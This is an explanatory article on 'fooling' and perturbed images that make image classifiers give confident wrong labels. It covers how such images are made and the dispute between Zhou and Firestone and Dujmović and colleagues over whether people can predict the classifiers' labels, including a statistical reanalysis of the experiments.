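# Whether people can predict how neural networks label fooling images

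## What fooling images are and why people were thought unable to read them

A fooling image is a picture with no evident object in it that an image classifier confidently labels as a familiar object. A classifier may label a square of coloured static "armadillo", or a set of slanted lines "baseball". *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) introduced the best-known examples and described them as unrecognisable to people. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reported that people can often pick out the label the classifier gave. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data, added new experiments and found much weaker agreement between people and classifiers. The dispute matters in psychology because many researchers treat these classifiers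 as models of human vision, and labelling objects in images where people see none makes them look like poor models.

### One label from a fixed list

A classifier takes in the colour values of an image's pixels and outputs one label from a list that its builders fixed before training. The older classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass small filters over the image in successive layers. Most of them learned their labels from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted under English nouns. The standard ImageNet competition uses 1,000 of those nouns. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, counts 118 dog breeds among them but only three kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver.

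For every image the network first computes one raw score per label. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores v_1 to v_N into confidences:

confidence in label j = e^(v_j) / (e^(v_1) + e^(v_2) + … + e^(v_N))

The confidences are all positive and add up to 1. The label with the highest confidence is the machine label. If 999 of the 1,000 labels tie on raw score and the remaining label scores 7 points higher, its confidence is about 52%; at 12 points higher, it is over 99%. Confidence depends only on the gaps between raw scores. Subtracting 100 from every raw score leaves every confidence unchanged, so an image with low raw scores for every label can get the same confidence as a sharp photograph.

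The softmax formula has no option for "none of these". Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, attribute much of the problem to this closed list of labels. In one of their examples, a network labels a photograph of rocks "baseball" because rocks are not on its list. The closest a softmax classifier can come to refusing is to spread its confidence evenly, giving 0.1% to each of 1,000 labels. Bendale and Boult found that discarding answers below a confidence threshold helps somewhat with photographs of unlisted things. It does not solve the problem of fooling images, because the search that produces them aims for high confidence. Their remedy adds an "unknown" output, which gains weight when an image's whole pattern of raw scores is far from the usual pattern for the winning label. This method rejected many fooling images, but they tested it on existing images, not on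 images evolved to get past it.

Networks can also be highly confident about meaningless images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fed 10,000 samples of random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. On 98.35% of them it put more than half of its confidence on a single digit, and on those its average confidence was 92.8%. They attribute this to the roughly linear way such networks respond, which makes some raw score keep growing as inputs move far from the training images in almost any direction. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a result of this kind for networks built from rectified linear units, a very common component. A confidence of 99% therefore measures how far one label outscored the others, and is poor evidence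 that the image looks like a photograph of anything.

### How Nguyen and colleagues evolved the images

Nguyen and colleagues used two trained CNNs. AlexNet was trained on 1.3 million photographs to assign the 1,000 ImageNet labels, and its top label was wrong on 42.6% of test photographs. LeNet, a much smaller network, classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and mislabels fewer than 1% of them.

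Their search imitates natural selection. The program starts with randomly generated images and keeps, for each label, the image that has drawn the highest confidence so far. It then picks one of the kept images at random, mutates it and runs the result through the network. The new image replaces the kept image for any label on which it draws higher confidence. The program repeats this for hundreds or thousands of generations. The network never changes and no person judges the images, so the network's confidence alone determines which images are kept.

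The effect of a mutation depends on the encoding, which is how the program stores a picture. Direct encoding stores the value of every pixel, using 28 × 28 grey values for a digit and three colour numbers for each of 256 × 256 pixels for an ImageNet picture. The numbers start out random. At first each has a 10% chance of changing in a mutation, and that rate halves every 1,000 generations. The resulting images look like television static.

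Indirect encoding stores each image as a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. The network combines simple functions such as sines and bell curves. A bell curve applied to the horizontal position makes the image symmetrical from left to right, and a sine applied to the vertical position makes it repeat from top to bottom. Mutations change the functions, their connections and the strength of those connections, so one mutation can redraw the entire image. The resulting images have stripes, grids and blobs of clean colour.

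LeNet was easy to fool with either encoding. Within 50 generations, the direct encoding produced an image for each digit that LeNet labelled with at least 99.99% confidence, and none of them resembled handwriting. AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence on the directly encoded images, which looked like static, was 21.59%, although images for 45 labels reached 99%. The indirect encoding reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations. The supplement to *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) gives AlexNet's median confidence on 50,000 real photographs as 60.3%, or 86.7% counting only those it labelled correctly.

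The effect also appears in networks newer than AlexNet. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, reran both searches on AlexNet, ResNet-50 (a later CNN) and ViT-B/16 (a transformer, a newer type of network). The table gives the median confidence in the intended label after a search of the original length.

| Network | Source | Direct encoding | Indirect encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Nguyen and colleagues | 99.99% | 99.99% |
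| AlexNet | Nguyen and colleagues | 21.59% | 88.11% |
| AlexNet | Gupta and colleagues | 25.89% | 90.81% |
| ResNet-50 | Gupta and colleagues | 28.67% | 51.62% |
| ViT-B/16 | Gupta and colleagues | 95.08% | 79.48% |

Static did poorly on AlexNet largely because the search ended too soon. When Gupta and colleagues gave the direct search a larger population and 50,000 generations, its median rose to 99.91%.

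Training networks to recognize fooling images has had mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues retrained AlexNet with 9,000 of its own fooling images under a 1,001st label, and its median confidence on newly evolved patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The same method failed on LeNet even after 15 rounds. Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer of each network and got little protection, except for ResNet-50 against static.

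A fooling image made for one network sometimes gets the same label from another. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting values gave the same label to about 64% of each other's images. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different design, agreement fell to 17% to 21%, still far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 labels. This matters when judging how well people predict the labels, because even a second network trained on the same photographs missed about four in five.

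### What they claimed about people

Nguyen and colleagues state in their abstract that it is possible to make images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" that networks label with near certainty, but they qualify this in the body of the paper. They concede that a viewer who already knows the label might in some cases discern features of the object in the static images, but hold that a viewer without that hint would not recognise it. They also grant that the indirectly encoded images often contain features of the labelled object. The "starfish" picture has orange against a watery blue, the "baseball" has red stitches across a pale ground, and the "remote control" is filled with rows of buttons. They list some pictures, including a chain-link fence, a bagel and a computer keyboard, as recognisable once the label is known.

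People who see a fooling image without its label supposedly cannot come up with the label, though they can sometimes find the reason for it once they are told. Both claims rest on the judgement of three researchers who knew the labels, because they ran no controlled test of anyone else. Their closest contact with outside viewers was an art competition at the University of Wyoming, which accepted a selection of the images and gave them an award, but this is little evidence of whether people can predict the labels. Zhou and Firestone later remarked that researchers had often repeated the assumption that people cannot read these images but had seldom checked it.

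Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures. They knew that the indirect encoding could produce them, because visitors to the website PicBreeder had used it to evolve images by choosing the ones they liked. AlexNet's top label for those images often fitted the name that the human breeder had chosen. Nguyen and colleagues explain the different outcome by proposing that the network learns only what separates one label from the others. An orange-and-blue patch may be enough to tell a starfish from 999 alternatives, so the evolved image doesn't need five arms. When they removed repeated elements from some pictures by hand, the network's confidence dropped a little, as one would expect if it adds up local features and relies little on the overall shape.

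Goodfellow and colleagues gave the patterns less weight because noise with no visible structure also fools networks. They concluded that the geometry in the evolved pictures comes from the search method and that the network does not need it. Gupta and colleagues later supported this with a search that starts from a black canvas, changes one pixel value at a time and keeps any change that raises the confidence. The search reached a median confidence of 98% on ResNet-50 after altering about 1% of the pixels. Both accounts can hold for the indirectly encoded images, because the encoding guarantees stripes of some sort and selection makes the baseball's stripes red. Whether people can read a fooling image may therefore depend as much on how it was made as on which network it fools.

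### Perturbed images

Fooling images are related to the better-known perturbed images, which are ordinary pictures altered, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier change its label. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first reported the effect in neural networks. In the stock example, an altered photograph of a panda still looks like a panda to people, but the network labels it "gibbon". Zhou and Firestone use "adversarial image" for both kinds.

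Zhang, Chen and Qian (2023) define the difference formally in *Fooling Examples*. Let f(x) be the classifier's label for image x, h(x) a person's answer and o(x) the correct answer. Both h(x) and o(x) can be "unk", for an unrecognisable image, but f(x) cannot. For a perturbed image, h(x) and o(x) are the same ordinary label from the classifier's list, and f(x) is a different label. For a fooling image, h(x) and o(x) are both "unk", but f(x) is still an ordinary label.

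This definition requires that people fail to recognize the image, but it leaves open whether they do fail on a given picture. Zhang and colleagues start with noise or a blank image, limit how far any pixel may change, and infer that the result must be as unreadable as the starting point. That inference is reasonable for slightly altered noise, but it would be a guess for the stripes and grids of Nguyen and colleagues.

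### What a test of people can measure

Most of the experiments use a forced choice, in which a person must pick one of the options shown, because "I don't know" is awkward to score. This puts the person in the same position as the classifier, which can't answer "I don't know" either. One option is the machine label, and the others are foils, labels that the classifier did not choose. The chance level is 50% with two options, 12.5% with eight, and about 2% with 48.

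Results from such a task bear on three questions, and much of the later quarrel comes from answering one with evidence for another.

With 48 images and two options for each, someone guessing blindly would match the network's label 24 times on average, give or take three or four. A score of 26 from one person could therefore easily be luck, but an average of 26 across 200 people is good evidence that people do better than chance, because luck would typically shift that average by only about a quarter of an image.

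Those two hundred people have beaten chance beyond reasonable doubt, but they have still missed the machine label on 22 of the 48 images. Guessing also inflates the number of matches. With two options, people who could read half of the images and guessed on the rest would score about 75%. Dujmović and colleagues stress this distinction between reliable agreement and a high degree of agreement.

People may choose the same label as the network without using the same features. Someone asked to choose between "starfish" and "remote control" for an orange shape on blue may well pick "starfish" on colour alone. The network may also have relied on colour, or on a fine texture that no viewer would notice, and the agreement score would be the same either way. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to change the alternative labels or the images and check whether people still agree with the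 network.

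## Experiments that asked people to guess the machine's label

In March 2019, Zhou and Firestone published eight experiments in which people guessed the labels that classifiers had given to adversarial images. Five experiments used fooling images from Nguyen and colleagues. The other three used perturbed images: altered handwritten digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and 3D models of everyday objects with altered surfaces. In all eight, most people matched the machine's label more often than chance would predict.

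### The task and the participants

Participants read about a machine that names what it is shown in a picture and sometimes "gives surprising answers". Every picture in the experiment had drawn a surprising answer, and participants guessed which answer the machine gave to each. Zhou and Firestone call this a machine-theory-of-mind task, after the psychologists' term for working out what another person believes. The task requires less than recognition does, because someone who sees only orange stripes can still judge which of two labels a classifier would be more likely to give them.

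The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each experiment had its own group of 200 people, except the last, which had 400. Zhou and Firestone excluded anyone who left before the end, and anyone whose median response time was under one second, because such people were probably clicking without looking. These rules removed 205 of the 1,800 participants, ranging from five in Experiment 6 to 39 in Experiment 3a, where every trial offered 48 labels to choose from. The results remained statistically reliable when the excluded people were included.

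In most of the experiments, each person saw the pictures one at a time, once each, in a new random order, and the machine's label was equally likely to be on any button. After each answer, the picture and buttons disappeared for half a second before the next trial. The published procedure does not include telling people whether their answers were right.

### The images

Zhou and Firestone stress that the people who made these images were trying to fool a classifier and did not design them for human viewers. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019), a blog post that reanalyzed the public data, disputes this for the 48 patterned images used in the first four experiments, saying they came from PicBreeder, where website visitors selected the images. This attribution is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues did print some PicBreeder images, but separately from the fooling images, which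 were selected using AlexNet's confidence.

The choice of the 48 images could have affected the results, because a researcher could pick readable images or unreadable ones. Firestone wrote in a signed review of the paper by Dujmović and colleagues that he and Zhou had used the images that Nguyen and colleagues displayed in their paper, rather than picking their own. This rules out bias from Zhou and Firestone's own selection, but the 48 are still not a random sample of fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues chose which images to print, and for at least one large figure they chose images to show how varied the results were.

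### How they scored agreement

Zhou and Firestone report mean agreement, the average share of images on which a person picked the machine label, only for Experiment 1. For all eight experiments, they report the share of people who picked the machine label more often than chance and the share of images on which people picked it more often than chance. They preferred these measures because a person's raw score also depends on attention, motivation and the time spent on each picture.

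The counts don't show how far each person scored above chance. In a two-option task with 48 images, a person who matches 25 adds as much to the count as a person who matches all 48. People guessing at random would score above chance about half the time, so the baseline for the last two columns of the table is roughly 50%, whatever the chance level of the task. Dujmović and colleagues later calculated mean agreement for all eight experiments, and it is much lower than these counts.

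| Experiment | Images | Network | Options | Chance level | People analysed | People above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 patterned fooling images | AlexNet | Machine label and a random label from the set | 50% | 185 | 98% | 94% |
| 2 | The same 48 | AlexNet | Network's first and second choices | 50% | 181 | 91% | 71% |
| 3a | The same 48 | AlexNet | All 48 labels | 2.1% | 161 | 88% | 79% |
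| 3b | The same 48 | AlexNet | All 48 labels, no mention of a machine | 2.1% | 174 | 90% | 81% |
| 4 | 8 static fooling images | AlexNet | The 8 images, for one given label | 12.5% | 167 | 81% | 100% |
| 5 | 100 altered digits | LeNet | The 9 digits other than the original | 11.1% | 164 | 89% | 73% |
| 6 | 22 photographs with a noise patch | Inception v3 | Machine label and a random label from the set | 50% | 195 | 87% | 100% |
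| 7 | 106 textured 3D objects | Inception v3 | Machine label and a random label from the set | 50% | 368 | 83% | 78% |

The percentages of people are fairly precise, with 95% confidence intervals of at most about six points either way. The percentages of images are less precise because there are fewer images. The 71% in Experiment 2 has an interval from 58% to 84%, and the 100% in Experiment 4 comes from only eight images, so the true share could plausibly be as low as 63%.

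### Patterned images and two labels

In Experiment 1, people saw 48 patterned images one at a time, each above two labels. One was AlexNet's label for the image, such as "pinwheel" or "bagel". The other was a random pick from the labels of the remaining 47 images. People chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time.

The 98% in the table is the share of the 185 people who chose the machine's label on more than 24 of the 48 images. Zhou and Firestone call this "surprisingly universal agreement". On 45 of the images, more people picked AlexNet's label than the random alternative. On the other three, people tended to prefer the random label, and Zhou and Firestone consider these the better adversarial images because people actively reject the machine's label. They add that they could not tell before collecting the data which images people would be able to read.

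A random foil makes the test weak. A person asked whether an orange-yellow blob is a "bagel" or a "pinwheel" may pick "bagel" merely because bagels are orange-yellow. Experiment 2 therefore replaced the random foil with the label that AlexNet ranked second for the same image. For the blob this was "pretzel", which is also curved and golden, so people could no longer rely on colour alone.

Agreement fell, but 91% of people still chose the network's first choice more often than its second. Agreement was above chance for 34 of the 48 images, compared with 45 in Experiment 1. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people pick up "deeper features" of the images than colour. They also concluded that people and the network rank the labels in a similar order, because people chose the network's second choice more often than they had chosen a random label, but less often than its first choice.

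The result supports the first conclusion only if people find the second-ranked label tempting. The pretzel is tempting, but Dujmović and colleagues doubt that second-ranked labels generally are. The second conclusion has a further weakness, because a second-ranked label that shared only its colour with the first would still be more attractive than a random label. We would therefore expect a drop like the one from 45 images to 34 whether people relied on deep or shallow features.

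### All 48 labels at once

A classifier trained on ImageNet chooses from 1,000 labels, while people in the first two experiments chose from two. Zhou and Firestone thought it impractical to show people 1,000 labels, so in Experiment 3a they showed all 48 labels at once. There, 88% of people matched the machine's labels more often than chance, and people as a group chose the machine's label more often than chance for 38 of the 48 images. Someone guessing blindly would match one image in 48 on average, so two matches were enough for a person to count as above chance.

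They also borrowed a measure from machine learning, where a classifier often gets credit if the right label is among its five best guesses. For each image, they ranked the 48 labels by how many people had chosen them and checked whether the label AlexNet had given with near certainty was in the top five. It was for 30 of the 48 images (63%), compared with the 10.4% expected by chance (5 out of 48).

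In his review of the paper by Dujmović and colleagues, Firestone explains that the experiment used 48 labels to make agreement as hard as possible, after concerns that beating chance with two options was not very impressive. He adds that participants often answered within a few seconds, too quickly to have read every label. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from people who never noticed the machine's label and might have chosen it if they had.

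Experiment 3b used the same images and 48 labels, but the instructions did not mention a machine. The screen asked "What is this?" and then which label the person would pick if they had to pick one. The results were similar, with 90% of people and 81% of images above chance, compared with 88% and 79% when people were guessing a machine's answer. Zhou and Firestone took this as evidence that their findings do not depend on the unusual task of guessing a machine's answer, and that people's own labelling overlaps with the network's.

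*An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* suggests that people in Experiment 3a may have ignored the instruction to think about a machine and simply named what each picture looked like to them, as people in 3b did. No further experiment tested whether they did. If so, the agreement is just as real, but the phrase "machine theory of mind" overstates what it shows. People can get these scores on patterned images by choosing the label that fits best, without any insight into how a classifier works.

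### Television static

The patterned images have visible parts, such as the red stitching of the "baseball", but the directly encoded images used in Experiment 4 look like coloured static. This experiment also reversed the task. Eight of the images stayed on the screen together. Each trial showed one label, such as "centipede" or "robin", beside five ImageNet photographs of that thing, and the person clicked on whichever of the eight images fitted it best.

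Random guessing would match the machine's label on one trial in eight, and 81% of people did better than that. People chose the machine's label at above-chance rates for all eight images, and for six of them it was the most common answer. Zhou and Firestone note that a close look at the static often reveals a small object-like patch near the middle. They still regard the result as evidence that people can infer machine labels from seemingly shapeless collections of pixels.

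They also suggest that the network's extreme confidence in such images may be less strange than it looks, because people too might appear highly confident if the whole group's answers were counted as votes and put through a softmax. Even a small lead can produce high confidence this way, depending on how the votes are scaled. Suppose that, out of 167 votes, seven of the eight images tie and the eighth leads by seven. With raw vote counts as input, the softmax gives the leader a confidence of 99.4%. With the same votes expressed as shares between 0 and 1, the leader gets 13%, barely more than the 12.5% it would get in an exact tie. The comparison therefore shows how little a softmax confidence means, but it provides hardly any evidence about what the participants saw.

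People's average score in this experiment rose with the trial number, with a correlation of 0.79 across the eight trial positions, and they did significantly better on their last trial than on their first. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* fitted a straight line to the same data, and the line rises from about 25% on the first trial to about 36% on the eighth. Each person saw the labels in a different random order, so the rise does not come from easier labels appearing later. Zhou and Firestone call this a powerful practice effect, and suggest that familiarity with adversarial images helps people read them and that training might help further.

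People may instead have worked by elimination, an explanation also given in the blog post. The same eight images stayed on screen while each label appeared once. Someone who had already chosen an image for "robin" could rule it out for "centipede", and would have fewer images to choose from on each later trial. Another reviewer of Dujmović and colleagues raised a similar worry, that people may treat a task with equal numbers of images and labels as a matching puzzle. The reviewer thought this would matter little with 48 items but would matter with far fewer.

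Elimination cannot explain why people scored about twice the chance level on the first trial, though, when they had no images to cross off. It may account for some, perhaps all, of the rise over later trials without any growth in skill, but it helps only people who have already made some correct matches. Someone who guesses blindly and never reuses an image is pairing eight images with eight labels at random, and still gets one in eight right on average on every trial.

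### Altered digits

The remaining experiments used perturbed images, in which a person sees an ordinary object and has to guess what else a classifier took it for. The digits in Experiment 5 came from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015). The paper's program takes a handwritten digit, such as a 4, and a target label, such as 7. It calculates how brightening each pixel would change LeNet's score for every digit. It picks the pair of pixels that best raises the score for 7 while lowering the others, turns both to full brightness, and repeats until LeNet labels the image a 7. To a person, the image still looks like a 4, with some speckles. The method worked on 97% of attempts and altered 4% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784.

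Papernot and colleagues concluded that people "cannot perceive the perturbation", because people went on naming the original digit as long as the program had changed fewer than about 14% of the pixels. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, since a person may notice the speckles and still name the original digit. They also found that the added pixels can visibly hint at the target digit. When their program started from a blank image, the target was clearly recognisable for 0, 2, 3 and 5.

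Zhou and Firestone showed people altered handwritten digits one at a time, while ten clean digits stayed on the screen. For each altered digit, people chose which of the nine digits other than the original they thought the machine had labeled it as. They report above-chance agreement with the machine for 89% of people and 73% of the 100 images.

The question differs from the one in Experiment 3b. Naming the picture would give the original digit, which is not an allowed answer, so people had to look for whatever might have caused the mistake. Their success shows that people can sometimes find the cause of a classifier's error once they know there is one. The result does not show whether the same speckles affect how people see the digit when nobody has told them to look.

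### Noise patches and textured objects

Zhou and Firestone acknowledge three weaknesses of the altered digits. The changes could cover up to 14% of the pixels, they often fell across the digit itself, and there were only ten possible labels. Experiment 6 used a less intrusive attack on photographs, with images from *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018). *LaVAN* confined the noise to a square of 42 by 42 pixels near the edge of a 299 by 299 photograph, which is about 2% of the picture and doesn't cover the main object. The attack adjusts the square to increase the network's raw score for the target label relative to its score for whichever label currently ranks highest. The network was Inception v3, a later CNN than AlexNet, and a suitable patch could make it label a daisy "jaguar" or a subway train "milk can".

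Zhou and Firestone took 22 of these photographs, each with a patch in the bottom right corner. The network had more than 75% confidence in the target label for each one. As in Experiment 1, people chose between the machine's label and a random label from the same set, but this time each label came with five ImageNet photographs, so people saw, for example, what a milk can looks like before deciding. People chose the machine's label more often than chance for all 22 images, and 87% of the people did so across the images.

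This is one of the two experiments with a perfect score for images, and the least surprising of the eight. Karmon and colleagues had already remarked that many of their patches contained fur, eyes or the overall shape of the target, and looked somewhat like a miniature version of it. Zhou and Firestone cite the remark and present the experiment as a test of whether untrained viewers agree, which they do. But a person who picks "milk can" over a random alternative when the patch is a small picture of a milk can has recognised an object, so we can infer little from this about pictures that contain no object.

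The images for Experiment 7 came from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, who wanted objects that a classifier would mislabel from many angles. Most perturbed images lose their effect when someone rotates or resizes them. Athalye and colleagues started with ten 3D models, among them a turtle, an orange, a baseball and a sofa, and kept their shapes fixed. For each they chose 20 target labels at random and searched for a new surface texture x′, close to the original texture x, that maximises

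average over views t of [ log P(target label | t(x′)) − λ · distance(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Each view t is a picture of the object from a random angle and distance under random lighting. The first term rewards textures that make Inception v3 confident in the target label across these views. The second penalises textures that look different from the original, and λ sets the size of the penalty. On average, the network gave the target label to 83% of new random views of the finished objects. Two objects were also 3D-printed, including a turtle that the network labelled "rifle" from most viewpoints.

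Zhou and Firestone chose 106 of these objects for which the network was more than 95% confident in the target label from at least three views. They showed people the three most confident views side by side, with the machine label, a random label from the set, and five example photographs for each label. An orange might have the machine label "power drill", with only some vague marks on its skin as a clue. Each person saw half of the objects. Performance was above chance for 83% of people and 78% of objects.

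The result is stronger evidence than the score suggests, because the search that produced the images worked against the participants. It penalised changes using a colour scale designed to match perceived differences, which favoured changes that are hard for people to see. Zhou and Firestone say that the makers of their images did not consider human vision, but here the makers did, in a way that should make the task harder. However, the foils were random, as in Experiment 1, so a vaguely metallic smudge could be enough for someone to choose "power drill" over an animal.

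### What Zhou and Firestone concluded

In the published paper, Zhou and Firestone conclude that human intuition is "a more reliable guide" to how a machine will label or mislabel an image than people had usually assumed. Their December 2018 preprint had said "far more reliable". They add that the results imply at least some meaningful similarity between the image features that people and machines use, or can use, to connect an image with a label. Adversarial images are therefore a less simple objection to comparing people with machines than they had seemed, though Zhou and Firestone grant that there may be other reasons to doubt the comparison.

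In his review of Dujmović and colleagues' paper, Firestone describes the aim even more narrowly, saying that he and Zhou had set out only to show that Nguyen and colleagues were wrong to call their images "totally" unrecognisable. He also quotes a message from Nguyen, who had read the experiments and agreed that the phrase "might have been an overstatement". There is little left to dispute about that claim, at least for the patterned images. Dujmović and colleagues replied that they dispute the stronger claims in Zhou and Firestone's paper, such as the abstract's statement that human and machine classification are "robustly related".

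Zhou and Firestone expected that people would be unable to decipher some adversarial images, such as the well-known perturbed panda that a machine labels a gibbon. The perturbation consists of thousands of tiny changes spread over every pixel, and they doubted that anyone could see the gibbon in it, even in a forced choice. They attributed this largely to the limits of human eyesight and computer screens. They also wondered whether an attack could be refined to produce only images that people cannot decipher, or whether researchers would always have to test the images on people to find out. They did not think their results made adversarial images any less dangerous in practice.

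The researchers also thought it unlikely that participants truly recognised most of the images, in the sense of quickly and spontaneously seeing a familiar object. They wrote that people probably could not easily name the target without some idea of the possible labels. They still considered the findings interesting for three reasons. Labels and context are known to help people identify degraded pictures of ordinary things, so it is natural that they help here. In practice, there are often few possible answers, as when someone sees odd marks on the number of a speed limit sign. The classifier also chooses from a fixed set of labels. The researchers conceded that their experiments may measure deliberate reasoning more than perception, but argued that this distinction may not apply to a CNN.

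## How agreement is counted and what the counts show

In Experiment 3a, where people chose from 48 labels, 88% of them scored above chance, but the average person matched the machine label on only 10% of the images. Zhou and Firestone reported the first figure, and Dujmović and colleagues calculated the second from the same answers. Both figures are correct, and most of the disagreement is about what readers can conclude from each.

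Mean agreement averages people's scores, while the above-chance count depends only on whether each person scored above chance. In Experiment 3, Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches out of 48 as above chance, along with half of the people who had exactly one.

### What blind guessers score

Suppose someone wears a blindfold and picks one of 48 labels at random for each of 48 images. The binomial formula gives the probability of exactly k matches:

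P(k) = C(48, k) × (1/48)^k × (47/48)^(48 − k)

C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose which k images match. The formula gives these probabilities:

| Matches out of 48 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 36.4% |
| 1 | 37.2% |
| 2 | 18.6% |
| 3 | 6.1% |
| 4 or more | 1.8% |

The last three rows add up to 26.4%. Adding half of the 37.2% with one match gives 45%, the share of people who would be counted as above chance if everyone guessed without seeing the images. With two options, the outcomes are symmetrical around 24 matches, so the same rule gives 50%.

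If everyone is equally good at the task and has a 10% chance of matching the machine on any image, instead of 1/48, the chance of no matches is 0.6%, of one match 3.4%, and of two or more 96.0%. The above-chance count is 96.0% plus half of 3.4%, or about 98%. Nearly everyone therefore counts as agreeing with the machine, although each person disagrees with it on about nine images in ten.

The result is similar with two options. If everyone has a 62% chance of matching the network on each of 48 images, 94.0% of people get more than 24 matches and 2.8% get exactly 24, so the count is about 95%. These people match the network on about 30 images, compared with 24 by guessing.

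The number of people who score above chance also rises with the length of the test. With two options and a true agreement of 55% for each person, about 76% of people would score above chance on 48 images and about 99% on 480. Their ability is the same in both tests, but luck affects their scores less on the longer one.

### Mean agreement in the eight experiments

The table lists the reported counts alongside the mean agreement that Dujmović and colleagues calculated from Zhou and Firestone's published data. The two columns before the last use the binomial formula. One gives the count expected if people guessed at random, and the other gives the count expected if every person had exactly the mean agreement and all images were equally hard.

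| Experiment | Images per person | Chance level | Mean agreement | Count for blind guessers | Count if everyone were average | Reported count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (two labels) | 48 | 50% | 74.18% | 50% | over 99% | 98% |
| 2 (first or second choice) | 48 | 50% | 61.59% | 50% | 95% | 91% |
| 3a (48 labels) | 48 | 2.08% | 10.12% | 45% | 98% | 88% |
| 3b (48 labels, "What is this?") | 48 | 2.08% | 9.96% | 45% | 98% | 90% |
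| 4 (static) | 8 | 12.5% | 28.97% | 46% | 83% | 81% |
| 5 (altered digits) | 100 | 11.11% | 16% | 43% | 89% | 89% |
| 6 (noise patches) | 22 | 50% | 73.49% | 50% | 99% | 87% |
| 7 (3D objects) | 53 | 50% | 59.55% | 50% | 92% | 83% |

(The original table by Dujmović and colleagues also converts the percentages for Experiments 5 and 6 into matches out of 9 and 10 images. People actually saw 100 digits and 22 photographs, but the slip affects only the conversion.)

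Mean agreement is above chance in every row, by margins ranging from five percentage points for the altered digits to about 24 in Experiments 1 and 6.

The altered digits have a higher count than the static images, 89% against 81%, although people did much better on the static images relative to chance. The digit experiment had 100 images and the static experiment had eight, and the formula predicts both counts to within two points from the mean agreement and the number of images. We should therefore expect a count of about 89% in Experiment 5 from people who match 16 digits in 100, when guessing would give them 11.

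In Experiments 3a, 3b, 6 and 7, the reported count is clearly lower than the formula predicts for identical participants. The participants must have differed from one another by more than luck would produce, and some probably performed at or near chance. Mean agreement alone would not show this.

Chance levels from 2% to 50% make the means hard to compare. A common correction assumes that a person either knows the machine label or guesses blindly, so the share of images the person knows is

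(agreement − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

This gives 48% for Experiment 1 and 8% for Experiment 3a, although both used the same 48 images. The share of images people could read can't have changed that much, so the assumption must be wrong. People evidently had partial knowledge, which often let them reject one random label but seldom let them reject 47. Zhou and Firestone's 74% therefore depends on the random foils as well as the images.

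### The spread across images and people

Averages can also hide large differences between images. In Experiment 3, agreement was high on a few images, such as the chain-link fence, because they look like the objects their labels name. Dujmović and colleagues report that agreement on 21 of the 48 images was "at or below chance levels".

Firestone corrected that wording when he reviewed the paper. In Experiment 3b, agreement was numerically above chance on 39 of the 48 images and below it on nine. Dujmović and colleagues counted 27 images on which agreement was reliably above chance, by a statistical test. The remaining 21 therefore include about a dozen on which people did slightly better than chance, by a margin that luck could explain. If no image were readable, we would expect one or two to pass such a test, so 27 is a lot, though well short of all 48.

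Dujmović and colleagues also ranked the 48 labels for each image by how many people had chosen them. On average, the machine label ranked 9th in Experiment 3a and 10th in Experiment 3b. It was the most popular answer for 12 images in Experiment 3a and 10 in Experiment 3b. If people had answered at random, it would have ranked around 24th and been the most popular answer for about one image. For most images, the answers were spread thinly over many labels, so taking the most popular answer would have matched the machine label far more often than random guessing but still missed it on at least three-quarters of the images.

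None of the 335 people in the two experiments matched the machine label on half of the images or more. Firestone objected that a fair critic would have started with Experiment 1 instead of the hardest of the eight tasks. In Experiment 1, the same kind of test shows agreement reliably above chance on more than 85% of the images. Dujmović and colleagues answered that they focused on Experiment 3 because they found its results the most impressive and because a long list of labels is closest to what a classifier faces. Both points are fair, and neither experiment can replace the other.

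An earlier conference paper, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2019), raised the same concern about the count of images. If 200 people guessed at random among 48 labels, about four would match the network's label for any given image, so five matches were enough to put the image above chance. But only 161 people remained in Experiment 3a after exclusions, so four matches were enough. An image could therefore count among the 79% that "showed human-machine agreement" even if 157 of the 161 people labelled it differently from the network.

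### Counting only reliable agreement

One remedy is a stricter count. The April 2019 blog post *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* puts a confidence interval around each person's and each image's agreement and counts only those whose whole interval is above chance. In Experiment 1, this reduces the share of images counted from 94% to 85.4% and the share of people from 98% to 81.2%. The post's mistaken statement that the images came from PicBreeder does not affect these numbers.

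The post describes 95% intervals throughout, but its code uses 99% intervals from Experiment 4 onwards, which require more matches. The table shows how many matches a person needed, according to the binomial formula, and how often a blind guesser would get that many.

| Experiment | Interval | Matches needed | Blind guessers who would pass | People who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 32 of 48 | 1.5% | 81.2% |
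| 2 | 95% | 32 of 48 | 1.5% | 31.3% |
| 3a | 95% | 4 of 48 | 1.8% | 47.4% |
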